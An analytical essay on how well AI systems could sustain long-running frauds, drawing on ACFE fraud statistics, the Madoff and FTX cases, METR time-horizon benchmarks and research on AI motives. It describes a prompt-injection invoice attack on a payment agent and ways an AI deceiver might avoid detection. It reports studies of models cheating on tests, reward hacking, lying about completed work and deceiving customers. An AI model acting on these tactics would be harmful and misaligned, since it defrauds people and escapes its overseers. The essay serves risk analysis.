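An AI system could partly get around the wait by opening 20 funds or shops at once, so that in five years it would have 20 track records instead of one. It would have to keep all of them looking respectable in the meantime, and the first would still take just as long to be ready.

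The formula also assumes that the fraudster does no work while waiting for the victim, but a fraudster can forge a document while the victim is thinking, and speed then saves even less time. *V* is not entirely fixed either. A prompt, reassuring answer may reach a victim before they have second thoughts. A polished reply within two seconds at four in the morning may reveal that the sender is not human, so an AI system posing as a person may have to slow down on purpose.

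### Whether a faster thief takes more

A fast thief might also use the time before discovery to steal more. In ACFE's survey of workplace frauds, the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third of the frauds were caught within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5 per cent that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. Thefts of cash on hand typically lasted nine months, while falsification of financial statements typically lasted 24 months.

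ACFE also reports the "velocity" of losses, which was $9,400 a month overall and ranged from $1,200 for cash-register frauds to $41,700 for falsified financial statements. For the individual types of fraud, the velocity matches the median loss divided by the median duration. It is therefore an average over the whole fraud and doesn't show how much another month without detection would add to the loss, although ACFE interprets the overall figure that way.

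Whether stealing ten times as fast brings in ten times as much depends on what leads to discovery. Suppose a thief steals $9,400 once a month until an annual audit ends the fraud after 12 months. That thief gets $112,800, and one who steals ten times as often gets $1.13 million. If there is no audit, but each theft has a one-in-twelve chance of giving the thief away, both thieves average 12 thefts and $112,800. The faster one is discovered after about five weeks on average, instead of a year.

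ACFE's figures fit the first case somewhat better. Groups of three or more fraudsters took $27,000 a month and people acting alone took $4,600, yet the median duration was 12 months for both. Owners and executives took $20,700 a month and their frauds lasted a median of 23 months, while ordinary employees took $6,300 a month and theirs lasted eight. In these cases, taking money faster evidently did not lead to earlier discovery. However, executives and groups of colleagues can override or evade checks that would stop a junior clerk. An AI agent with a clerk's access might issue ten times the usual number of refunds in a day and set off an alarm that an executive could avoid.

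Speed should help more with hiding a theft. Only 11 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's survey involved no concealment. The fraudsters forged physical documents in 39 per cent of cases and electronic ones in 28 per cent. An AI system can write a plausible electronic invoice in seconds, but it would need help to file a paper one.

### When the payer is an AI agent too

In many frauds, *V* is mostly a person's hesitation. That delay could disappear if people let AI agents pay on their behalf. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. The agent sends the money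 to the new account, and the owner never sees the invoice.

With *V* close to zero, the formula reduces to *T* = *L*/*s*, so a fraudster who works 100 times as fast finishes 100 times sooner. Parallelism would also help, since one piece of hidden text might work on every business that uses the same agent. For the same reason, the agent's developer could block the trick everywhere with a single update.

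The example is hypothetical. The nearest real case in the commentary is Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer that went into administration in January 2026 and whose website then closed. Fraudsters set up copycat sites, and in June the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers. Those customers still made the payments themselves, so they had delegated only the search. Shopping by agent is also still uncommon. John Lewis, a large British department store, said AI agents accounted for 2.5 per cent of searches, up from 0.3 per cent a year earlier.

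An agent's authority also limits what a fraudster can take. If each invoice must be under £1,000, stealing £1 million requires more than a thousand successful attempts. This trick would not work on an agent that could pay only existing suppliers, using verified bank details.

British payment law assumes that a person decides to pay, so it is unclear who would bear the loss. A business that told its agent to settle invoices has arguably authorised the payment, so it may not qualify for the refund that banks owe on unauthorised ones. Since October 2024 banks have also had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but as RUSI points out, the rules refer to deceiving "a consumer" and do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software. If banks do have to pay for agents' mistakes, they will have good reason to bring back a human check, which would raise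 *V* again.

### Faster defenders, and slower payments

Defenders can automate their work too. In ACFE's survey, frauds detected by automated monitoring of transactions or data had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 months for those detected by a tip and 24 for those the police brought to the victim's attention. Monitoring may not explain the difference, since software may be best at finding frauds that would have surfaced early anyway. It also detected few of the frauds. ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method includes 50 cases found by automated monitoring and 341 found by a tip.

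A program can check a payment in a fraction of a second, so seven months is a surprisingly long time. The delay presumably came from waiting for enough suspicious payments for the software to recognise a pattern, and then for somebody to read the alert and act on it. Defenders have their own *L* and *V*, and speeding up the labour alone helps them as little as it helps the fraudster.

The US Treasury said that using machine learning to identify cheque fraud faster had led to the recovery of $1 billion in the 2024 financial year. The figure is the department's own, and it does not show how much money slower methods would have recovered.

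Banks can also lengthen *V* by holding payments. Since October 2024, British law has allowed them to do this for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A faster fraudster can't shorten the wait, which gives the victim time to talk to a relative or the police. But an AI deceiver could spend the whole wait, day and night, persuading the victim not to talk to them.

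### Is lying tiring?

Tirelessness would be especially useful to a liar if lying wore people out. Psychologists have good reason to think that lying takes more effort than honesty, since a liar has to hold back the truth, invent an alternative and remember it. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) pooled 114 laboratory studies of response times and found that people took longer to lie than to tell the truth, and that the difference was large.

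The evidence that this effort exhausts a limited supply of mental energy is weaker. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2018) tested a related idea by pooling 21 studies in which some participants did a second mental task while answering. If lying uses up scarce mental capacity, the extra task should slow lies more than truths. Instead, the gap narrowed slightly because truthful answers slowed down more.

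These experiments mostly measure quick answers to simple questions, and the experimenter tells participants when to lie. A fraudster who has told clients the same story for ten years has had a lot of practice. So the research supports the claim that lying takes a moment's extra effort, but it does not show that long frauds collapse because the liar gets tired. Madoff's collapsed when clients tried to withdraw more money than he had.

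A language model performs roughly the same computation for each word, whether the sentence is true or false. A model that reasons at length before it answers may need more words to keep a lie consistent with earlier ones, which takes more time and money, but lying need not become harder for it with repetition.

### Fraudsters who never take a holiday

Some human fraudsters seem afraid to take time off. ACFE's survey asks examiners whether the fraudster refused to take holidays. In cases where they did, the median loss was $250,000 and the fraud lasted a median of 18 months, compared with $104,000 and 12 months across all cases. Refusing holidays may not be the cause of the difference. Colleagues are more likely to notice missed holidays when a fraud lasts for years, and someone hiding a large theft has more reason to stay at their desk. Refusing holidays was also not among the eight most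 common warning signs.

A bookkeeping fraud called lapping shows how an absence can expose a fraudster. A clerk steals customer A's payment, enters customer B's payment under A's name when it arrives, then covers B with customer C's money, and so on. The clerk has to be there to handle every payment and every call from a puzzled customer. If the clerk goes away for two weeks, a colleague enters the payments under the right names, and a customer who has already paid appears to owe money. This is why American bank regulators have long encouraged banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off.

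A clerk's fraud comes to light during a holiday because somebody else does the work, so being tireless doesn't protect an AI agent if its employer makes it hand over its work. Nobody offers an AI bookkeeper a holiday, so it can't arouse suspicion by refusing one. Its employer would have to create the equivalent by cutting off its access for a while and giving the work to a person or an unrelated model. A second copy of the same model would be a poor replacement, because it may make the same mistakes or simply accept the first copy's notes. An employer could arrange these handovers every month at short notice, which human staff would hardly tolerate.

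An AI deceiver that runs its own personas has no employer to suspend it, but it may still face unplanned absences when a platform bans an account, a server fails or a developer withdraws the model. A replacement model that writes in a different style could puzzle a victim who has talked to the old one for months.

### What goes wrong in long runs

AI systems can fail in ways that look like fatigue. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent that works for weeks has to drop old text or summarize it. If a summary omits a persona's sister, the agent may say the following week that the persona is an only child. Errors can also build up, because the agent reads its own earlier messages and may treat a mistake in them as a fact. The persona's manner may gradually change as well. Even over seven days, the agent in Gressel and colleagues'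 trust experiment had some memory slips.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation to study this kind of failure, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent runs a vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but the agent has to keep doing all of them. Every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a shortage of memory does not seem to explain them.

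Those were the models of early 2025, and later ones have done better. Andon Labs reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the leader on Vending-Bench 2, showed no sign of decline in its tool use over the benchmark's simulated year. (Some agents in these simulations have also deceived customers or suppliers, but that bears on motive, not stamina.) This steadiness is impressive, but the simulation doesn't include an auditor looking for contradictions.

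Even rare slips add up over a long fraud. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making a mistake bad enough to expose it, its chance of lasting five years is 0.999^1,825, or about 16 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the daily risk would have to be below about 1 in 17,000. The same arithmetic applies to people. Madoff lasted for well over a decade, so either he made very few serious mistakes or his clients overlooked them.

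An AI deceiver could reduce the risk by keeping a searchable record of everything each persona has claimed, and by having a second copy of itself check every message before it goes out. A human liar can also keep notes, but searching ten years of them during a conversation would be slow.

Working without a break also costs money. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own researchers in October. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and agents did 5.7 eight-hour "working days" per researcher per day. That works out to roughly $420 for eight hours of work, or $38,000 a month for an agent that never stops. That is four times what a typical workplace fraud in ACFE's survey brings in. A fraud should cost much less to run, because it needs far less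 computing than AI research and consists largely of waiting. Being able to work all night is useful only if there is profitable work to do.

### What METR's time horizons can tell us

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how well AI agents handle longer tasks. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of software tasks, has an agent attempt them, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human working time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is stricter and therefore shorter. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the agent stops working after 16 hours.

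In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon estimates. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives its horizon at 50 per cent success as roughly 16 hours. "At least 16 hours" is safer, since METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the horizon at 80 per cent success as 4 hours. The drop is steeper for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

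We can work out what METR's type of curve would imply for other lengths of task. If it passes through 50 per cent at 16 hours and 80 per cent at 4 hours, the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is

success = 16 / (16 + *t*)

A 99 per cent chance of success requires a task that would take a person no more than about ten minutes. For a task that would take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year, the chance is 0.8 per cent. Neither figure is a measurement. METR explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR (2026) also notes that the two horizons are not independent, because the curve has so few parameters that doing better on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

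It is also unclear whether a fraud kept up for years is one very long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, the 77,000 small thefts that would match FTX's customer losses are mostly short tasks, and an agent with a time horizon of a few hours might manage them. But a fraud is more like one long task the more each step depends on earlier ones. A fund like Madoff's is therefore harder to classify, because each false monthly statement is quick to write but has to agree with every earlier statement and with whatever the client has heard by phone.

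Repeating an attempt does not necessarily help. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that always fails at a necessary part of a fraud, such as calming an angry client, cannot complete the fraud by trying again.

METR's software tasks differ from fraud in other ways. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score them automatically, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have severe consequences. A long fraud involves victims, rivals and investigators who react to the fraudster, and one bad mistake can end it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals may change during real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced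 panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent success is a low bar. It is especially low for a fraud that must survive repeated audits.

Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23 and 13 per cent. Naam calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*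 (Hong, 2026) also found that, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees.

A fraud may not need work of that standard. Researchers check whether code runs, but Madoff's clients accepted statements of trades that never took place. An AI deceiver could therefore fool trusting victims for longer than the low success rates on research suggest, though those rates are more relevant once a suspicious accountant starts asking questions.

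METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. A fraudster also needs judgement, for example when deciding whether to reassure a nervous client or say nothing.

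METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, though the pace has been closer to four months for more recent models. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, which is about four years at the slower pace and a little over two at the faster one. However, some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Going from days to years could be harder or easier than the trend suggests, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence either way.

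## Having no wish to spend the money

How long a fraud lasts also depends on what happens to the money. Many human fraudsters have a consumption motive, the wish to spend the proceeds on their own comfort, status or family. An AI deceiver has no such motive, which might help it in two ways. It would show no sudden wealth to make people suspicious, and it would keep money that a person would spend. These advantages are separate, because a clerk's new car may attract attention even though it costs little, while a rich financier can spend millions without surprising anyone.

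### Signs of sudden wealth

In 39 per cent of the workplace frauds in ACFE's survey, the fraudster was living beyond their means. This has been the most common behavioural warning sign since the association began tracking them in 2008. Financial difficulties came second, at 29 per cent, and the two can overlap. An AI agent doing an employee's job would probably show neither sign.

The figures don't show that spending got these people caught. Examiners reported the signs after their investigations, when they already knew who had taken the money, and expensive holidays look more suspicious once you know that the person taking them is a thief. Frauds most often came to light through a tip, which may have had nothing to do with spending. In 16 per cent of cases the examiner reported no red flags, and the median loss in those cases was $94,000, compared with $125,000 where there was at least one.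 So fraudsters who showed no signs did not typically steal more, though this may be because larger thefts pay for more noticeable spending.

ACFE also has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom live beyond their means. Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees are stealing, and 39 per cent of the thieves and 10 per cent of the honest staff seem to spend too much. About 103 people will seem to overspend, and only four of them will be thieves. Thieves will make up 0.7 per cent of the remaining employees, compared with 1 per cent of the whole staff. On these assumptions, an AI agent that never displayed any wealth would look only slightly more trustworthy than average.

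We also can't tell from the survey how common other motives are. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for "personal enrichment" by misusing the employer's resources, so its cases will naturally include many people who enjoyed the money. On a strict reading, the definition excludes an employee who stole only to fund a political cause, and an AI agent that stole to pay for computing. Examiners may not have applied it that strictly. In cases of falsified financial statements, 16 per cent of the fraudsters were under excessive pressure from within the organisation, compared with 5 per cent in all cases, so some may have cared more about meeting a target than about buying anything.

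### How much longer the money would last

The second advantage is easiest to see in a Ponzi scheme, which survives as long as it has cash. Suppose a scheme holds 100 (in millions of dollars, say), takes in 10 a year from new deposits, pays out 15 in withdrawals, and the fraudster spends 1. Its cash falls by 6 a year and lasts 16.7 years. Without the personal spending it falls by 5 a year and lasts 20. In general,

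years of survival = cash / (withdrawals + spending − deposits)

Personal spending is only a sixteenth of the money going out in this example, but eliminating it makes the scheme last a fifth longer because new deposits cover most of the withdrawals. The benefit is much smaller when customers withdraw a lot of their money. Starting cash is 100 and deposits are 10 a year throughout the table.

| Withdrawals a year | Survival with spending of 1 a year | Survival without it | Time gained |
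|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50 years | 100 years | 50 years |
| 15 | 16.7 years | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| 15 at first, rising by 10 per cent a year | 8.0 years | 8.4 years | about 4 months |
| 60 | 1.96 years | 2 years | about 2 weeks |

The third row is the most realistic for a scheme that has run for some time. Customers' statements show profits that do not exist, so the amount they feel entitled to withdraw keeps growing. Frugality helps most when a scheme is almost in balance, and hardly at all once customers are rushing to withdraw their money.

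### Where Madoff's money went

Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee who recovers money for Madoff's customers, has tried to trace what the family received. His *Complaint* against Madoff's wife, Ruth, itemises at least $44.8 million from the six years before the firm's collapse. Less than a fifth of that went on her credit card bills ($3.2 million) and yachts ($5.1 million). Much of the rest went into investments in her name. Three days before Madoff's arrest, his firm paid about $11 million for the largest, a stake in a company controlled by a property developer.

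Other relatives allegedly received more. Baker & Hostetler, Picard's law firm, sued Madoff's brother, sons and niece for at least $198.7 million. By 2012 the claim was $255.3 million and the defendants included three current or former wives of the sons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s family, daughters-in-law sued for $255.3 million* (2012). Picard alleged that the money had paid for business ventures, homes, cars and boats.

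The two claims come to about $300 million, or 1.7 per cent of the $17.5 billion in lost principal reported in Financial Advisor's *Madoff Bankruptcy Costs Top $1 Billion Six Years After Fraud*. This total is only a rough measure of the family's consumption, because it rests on a plaintiff's allegations, includes investments and leaves out some of what Madoff himself spent. Still, the family's true consumption would have to be many times higher to account for much of the loss.

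Supporting Madoff's legitimate-looking trading business cost considerably more. In *Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky*, an analysis for the trustee, Dubinsky (2024) found that about $800 million of clients' money went to that business in more than 185 transfers over ten years. Staff disguised many of the transfers as trading profits. Between 2000 and September 2008, the transfers made up 56 per cent of the revenue that Madoff's firm reported to regulators. Without them, the trading business would have made no profit from 2002 at the latest.

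It is hard to say whether this subsidy was consumption. The business employed Madoff's relatives, so part of the money presumably became family income. But a profitable trading firm also gave clients a reason to trust Madoff and made his family's wealth look earned. An AI deceiver with no family might still have to pay for something similar if it wanted wealthy clients.

Most of the money went to other customers. Collura (2019), in *Expert Report of Lisa M. Collura*, also written for the trustee, examined ten years of bank records and found that billions of dollars came in from customers and billions went back out to them. This is partly why Picard has recovered so much, since he could sue customers who had withdrawn more than they put in. The Madoff Trustee's *10 Year Look Back* puts total payments to customers at $14.8 billion by July 2026.

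Lavish spending did not bring Madoff down. *Records Show Billions Withdrawn Before Madoff Arrest* (Henriques and Kouwe, 2009) reported that customers withdrew about $12 billion in 2008, half of it in the three months before his arrest, or about $65 million a day. At that rate, if the family had left the $300 million in the fund, it would have lasted less than five more days.

Spending less might have helped more in an earlier crisis. Dubinsky found that withdrawals far exceeded deposits between October 2005 and April 2006, and that the fund nearly collapsed. Madoff raised $407 million by borrowing $145 million from JPMorgan Chase, with a customer's bonds as security, and taking $262 million from the trading business's bank account. Even if the family had received all of the $300 million before then, leaving it in the fund would not have covered the gap, though keeping the $464 million that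 went to the trading business from 2000 to 2005 would have. But without that money, the business would have reported much worse results, and some clients might have left sooner.

### Where FTX's money went

FTX's spending is harder to classify. Its bankruptcy managers reported in March 2023 that the founders and senior employees had received $3.2 billion in payments and loans, including $2.2 billion for Bankman-Fried. Some of the loans paid for investments and political donations, so the $2.2 billion greatly overstates what he spent on himself. The managers separately listed more than $240 million of luxury property in the Bahamas, or 3 per cent of the $8 billion that customers lost. Prosecutors put political donations made with customers' money at more than $100 million, a little over 1 per cent of the loss.

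Those sums are large by ordinary standards, but they did not create an $8 billion shortfall. Much more went to repaying Alameda's lenders and to investments, some of which did well. FTX put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic, and the bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. But money tied up in a company is almost as useless to a fraud facing a run as money already spent. The stake was no help in November 2022, when customers wanted cash within hours.

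FTX is a better guide than Madoff's fund to a deceiver that wants money for something other than luxury. Bankman-Fried said he wanted to give most of his fortune away, but he still put customers' money into projects he could not quickly turn back into cash. An AI deceiver that spent stolen money on computing power or political influence would also struggle to repay victims if they could ask for their money back. After a one-off theft, it would have no withdrawals to meet and could spend the money however it liked.

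### What an AI would have to buy

An AI deceiver would have to pay for computers to run on, and it may also have to pay for accounts, identity documents and human helpers. Running one agent non-stop at OpenAI's list prices costs $38,000 a month, a little less than Ruth Madoff's credit card bills, which averaged about $44,000 a month over the six years in Picard's complaint. In the Ponzi example, an AI that spent 1 a year on computing would run out of cash after 16.7 years, the same as the human who spent 1 a year on luxuries.

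Computing is a minor expense for a very large fraud. A hundred such agents would cost about $46 million a year, which is 0.4 per cent of what Madoff's customers withdrew in 2008. The expense matters more to a small chat scam. If it kept up 1,000 conversations at a dollar a day each, it would spend $365,000 a year on computing, and if it took $2,000 from each victim, it would need a new one every other day just to cover that.

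When money is short, computing is also harder to give up than luxuries. A human fraudster can put off buying a boat and continue the fraud. An AI deceiver can run fewer copies of itself, but then it can talk to fewer victims, and if it stops paying for servers it stops operating. It could avoid the bill by using its developer's computers or breaking into someone else's, but the owner might notice the extra load.

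Colleagues and neighbours would not see these purchases. Many ordinary companies spend $40,000 a month on rented computers, so a bill of that size is unlikely to raise suspicion by itself. But the company renting out the computers has a record of the account, the payments and the usage. A human fraudster can spread stolen money across restaurants, shops and holidays, and spend some of it in cash. An AI deceiver would probably send much of its money to a few suppliers that keep good records, which could help investigators once they had a lead.

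An AI agent inside a company may be easier to catch than a human employee. ACFE's red flag is living beyond one's means or known sources of income. A human employee's salary, savings, working spouse or inheritance could explain a new car. An AI agent normally has no income, so if it controlled a bank account or rented servers that nobody had approved, there would be no such innocent explanation, however small the sums. But the employer would have to be looking for such accounts, and an agent that opened them under a false name would be harder to link to them.

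If an AI pays people to help, their spending could also produce the signs of wealth that the AI itself lacks. Someone paid $5,000 a month to pass on payments may well spend it on the same things as any other fraudster.

### Growing faster, or merely larger

An AI deceiver with no interest in luxuries could reinvest all its profits in the fraud. Suppose the fraud earns 50 per cent a year on the money invested. If a human fraudster spends a fifth of the profit and reinvests the rest, the operation grows by 40 per cent a year. If an AI reinvests everything, its operation grows by 50 per cent. After five years the human's operation is 5.4 times its original size and the AI's is 7.6 times. After ten years the figures are 29 and 58.

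This assumes there is always something profitable to buy. In Herley's example with one viable target in 100 and very cheap conversations, the fraudster already finds 9,997 of the 10,000 possible victims in a population of a million. By reinvesting the $19.8 million profit in more conversations, the fraudster could find at most three more victims. The AI would have to move to new populations or invent new scams, which might pay less.

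For much of the fraud, Madoff had more cash than he could use. Collura found that Madoff's firm regularly put the surplus into overnight deposits, Treasury bills and other safe short-term investments. The interest on the Treasury bills never exceeded 1 per cent of a year's withdrawals. An AI deceiver in the same position could look for better investments, but it would need to be able to make money honestly, and it might be unable to sell the investments in a run.

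A larger operation is also more likely to attract attention. If every theft carries the same risk of exposing the whole operation, extra copies, like extra speed, bring in the money and lead to discovery sooner without increasing the total stolen. The copies cost money, so less is left at the end. Reinvestment is more useful if it lowers the risk of each theft, for example by paying for separate accounts and computers for each group of personas.

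An AI that saves the 1 a year a human fraudster might spend on luxuries still has to choose how to use it. It can keep the money in reserve, which gives the Ponzi scheme in the example 3.3 extra years, or spend it on expansion, which makes a fraud grow faster. A dollar spent on servers is no longer there when a customer asks for it.

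## What moves an AI to deceive, and what might deter it

An AI deceiver with no interest in luxuries would still need some reason to steal. The best-known account of why trusted people steal comes from Donald Cressey, an American criminologist who interviewed prisoners who had stolen money entrusted to them. In *Other People's Money*, he concluded that such people have a financial problem they feel unable to share, realise they can solve it secretly by abusing their position, and justify the theft to themselves in a way that lets them still see themselves as trustworthy.

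AGA's *The Fraud Triangle*, from an American association for government accountants, calls these elements pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. A typical pressure is a gambling problem, according to the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *The "Fraud Triangle"*, and a typical rationalisation is "I'll pay the money back". (*Deconstructing the origins of Cressey’s Fraud Triangle* traces part of the idea to an earlier researcher, Riemer, and notes that ACFE promoted the model.)

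### Cressey's conditions in an AI

Opportunity has the plainest counterpart. An AI agent has it whenever it can reach money, private files or the code that scores its work.

Pressure is less obvious in an AI than in a human fraudster, who may have debts to pay. But 80,000 Hours describes a case from METR's research in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, and found that the account for it had run out of credit. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, so it searched online for a free model and used that, when it could have told the user that the account was empty.

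Embezzlers often hide a debt out of shame, whereas an AI agent may hide a failure because of how its developer trained it. If training scores an honest "I couldn't do this" the same as any other failure, the agent gains nothing by admitting the problem but may earn full marks for a convincing fake. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for the previous model. If the scoring is to blame, developers could reduce the incentive to lie by rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible.

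AI systems also produce rationalisations. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents assessed their own conduct after competing for a client's business, and even those that admitted deceiving someone said it had been necessary to win or gave it a milder name, such as "bluffing". Rogero (2026) surveyed reward hacking for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The survey, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a similar result from a test of cheating. The model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of the episodes, and models often presented the cheat as legitimate problem-solving.

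It is harder to tell whether an AI must justify a lie before it can tell one. Cressey thought that a thief's excuse comes before the theft and makes it possible. If a researcher asks a model afterwards why it lied, the explanation it gives may have had no part in causing the lie. Models are trained on a great many human excuses, so the model may be imitating them.

### Few executives weighed the costs

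Economists often follow Gary Becker in modelling crime as a calculation in which the offender weighs the expected gain against the expected punishment. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who compared AI schemes with Madoff's fraud, looked for this reasoning when he talked and wrote to nearly 50 convicted executives, including Madoff. He told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that he mostly did not find it.

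One example in Soltes's *Why they do it* (2016) is Sam Waksal, the head of the drug company ImClone, who was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. After receiving bad news about the company, Waksal phoned his daughter and told her to sell her shares, which were worth a couple of million. Regulators routinely look for such trades, and Waksal could not explain why he had done it. One chapter of the book takes its title from the remark "I never once thought of the costs versus rewards".

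Soltes argues that knowing an action is wrong does not stop people unless they also feel that it does harm, and they hardly feel harm to strangers they never see. He told Parloff (2016), in *A Harvard Professor Studied Infamous White-Collar Criminals. Here’s What He Learned*, that the executives would never have taken $5 from his wallet, though some had taken far more from his retirement account. Very few of the executives felt much remorse.

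These interviews have the same weakness as ACFE's survey, because people who calculate carefully may be less likely to end up in prison. Convicted executives may also prefer to remember a crime as a thoughtless lapse. Still, Waksal's call is hard to explain as a calculation.

An AI deceiver would know most of its victims only as text, which would make them distant in Soltes's sense. Nobody knows whether an AI has anything like the feeling that stops a person from taking a wallet. Any restraint it has comes from training, and might be just as strong when the victims are distant. Unlike Soltes's executives, AI systems often write out a plan before they act, so Becker's model may describe some of them better than it described Waksal.

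### Finishing the task, or seeming to

The motive with the most evidence is completing an assigned task or getting a good score. Developers train models partly by reinforcing whatever scores well, and a cheat that fools the scorer gets the same reinforcement as a real solution. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model on information about what its users, its developer and the grading software each preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

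In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

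Sol cheated so much that METR considers none of its estimates of Sol's time horizon reliable. The estimate at 50 per cent success was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. With the cheating attempts excluded, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

Asking a model not to cheat may make little difference. Rogero cites a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts, whether or not the instructions included "Please do not cheat". The rate was 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack" (reward hacking is the technical term for this kind of cheating), and 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The smaller differences may be due to chance.

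This evidence is a weak guide to an AI's lasting aims. METR was mainly testing what Sol could do, and notes that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A model that cheats to pass a test may have no goal that outlasts the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, states that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority when tasks were hard. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Even the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were apparently trying to cheat on their tests.

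### Lying for an employer

An AI agent may also deceive outsiders to benefit the company it works for. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader under pressure to perform, and it traded on inside information and concealed this. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer experiments have found similar behaviour in commercial settings.

A false statement in such experiments may be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this by first asking each model a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund under the company's policy. The researchers look for lies only when the model answered correctly. The model then plays a customer-service agent, and another AI plays the customer.

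The experiment covered 18 models and 112 cases, from airline refunds to debt collection. In 64 cases the company owed the customer what they asked for, and in the other 48 it was right to refuse. Each model handled every case under three sets of instructions. One gave it a business reason to refuse but never mentioned lying, one told it to lie, and one gave it no conflicting incentive. Under each set, the customer started with high, medium or low trust in the agent, so there were nine versions of each case and 18,144 conversations in all.

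Some models rarely lied when they had only the business incentive, while others lied in several of the eight business areas. Explicit instructions to lie made most models lie much more. In five of the eight areas, the most common way to lie was to invent a company policy.

Some models will lie about things they know when an employer gives them a profit motive, but the motive doesn't affect all models alike. The experiment does not show that any of them cared about the profit. An agent that lies about refunds because its instructions favour the company might just as readily be generous to customers if the instructions favoured them.

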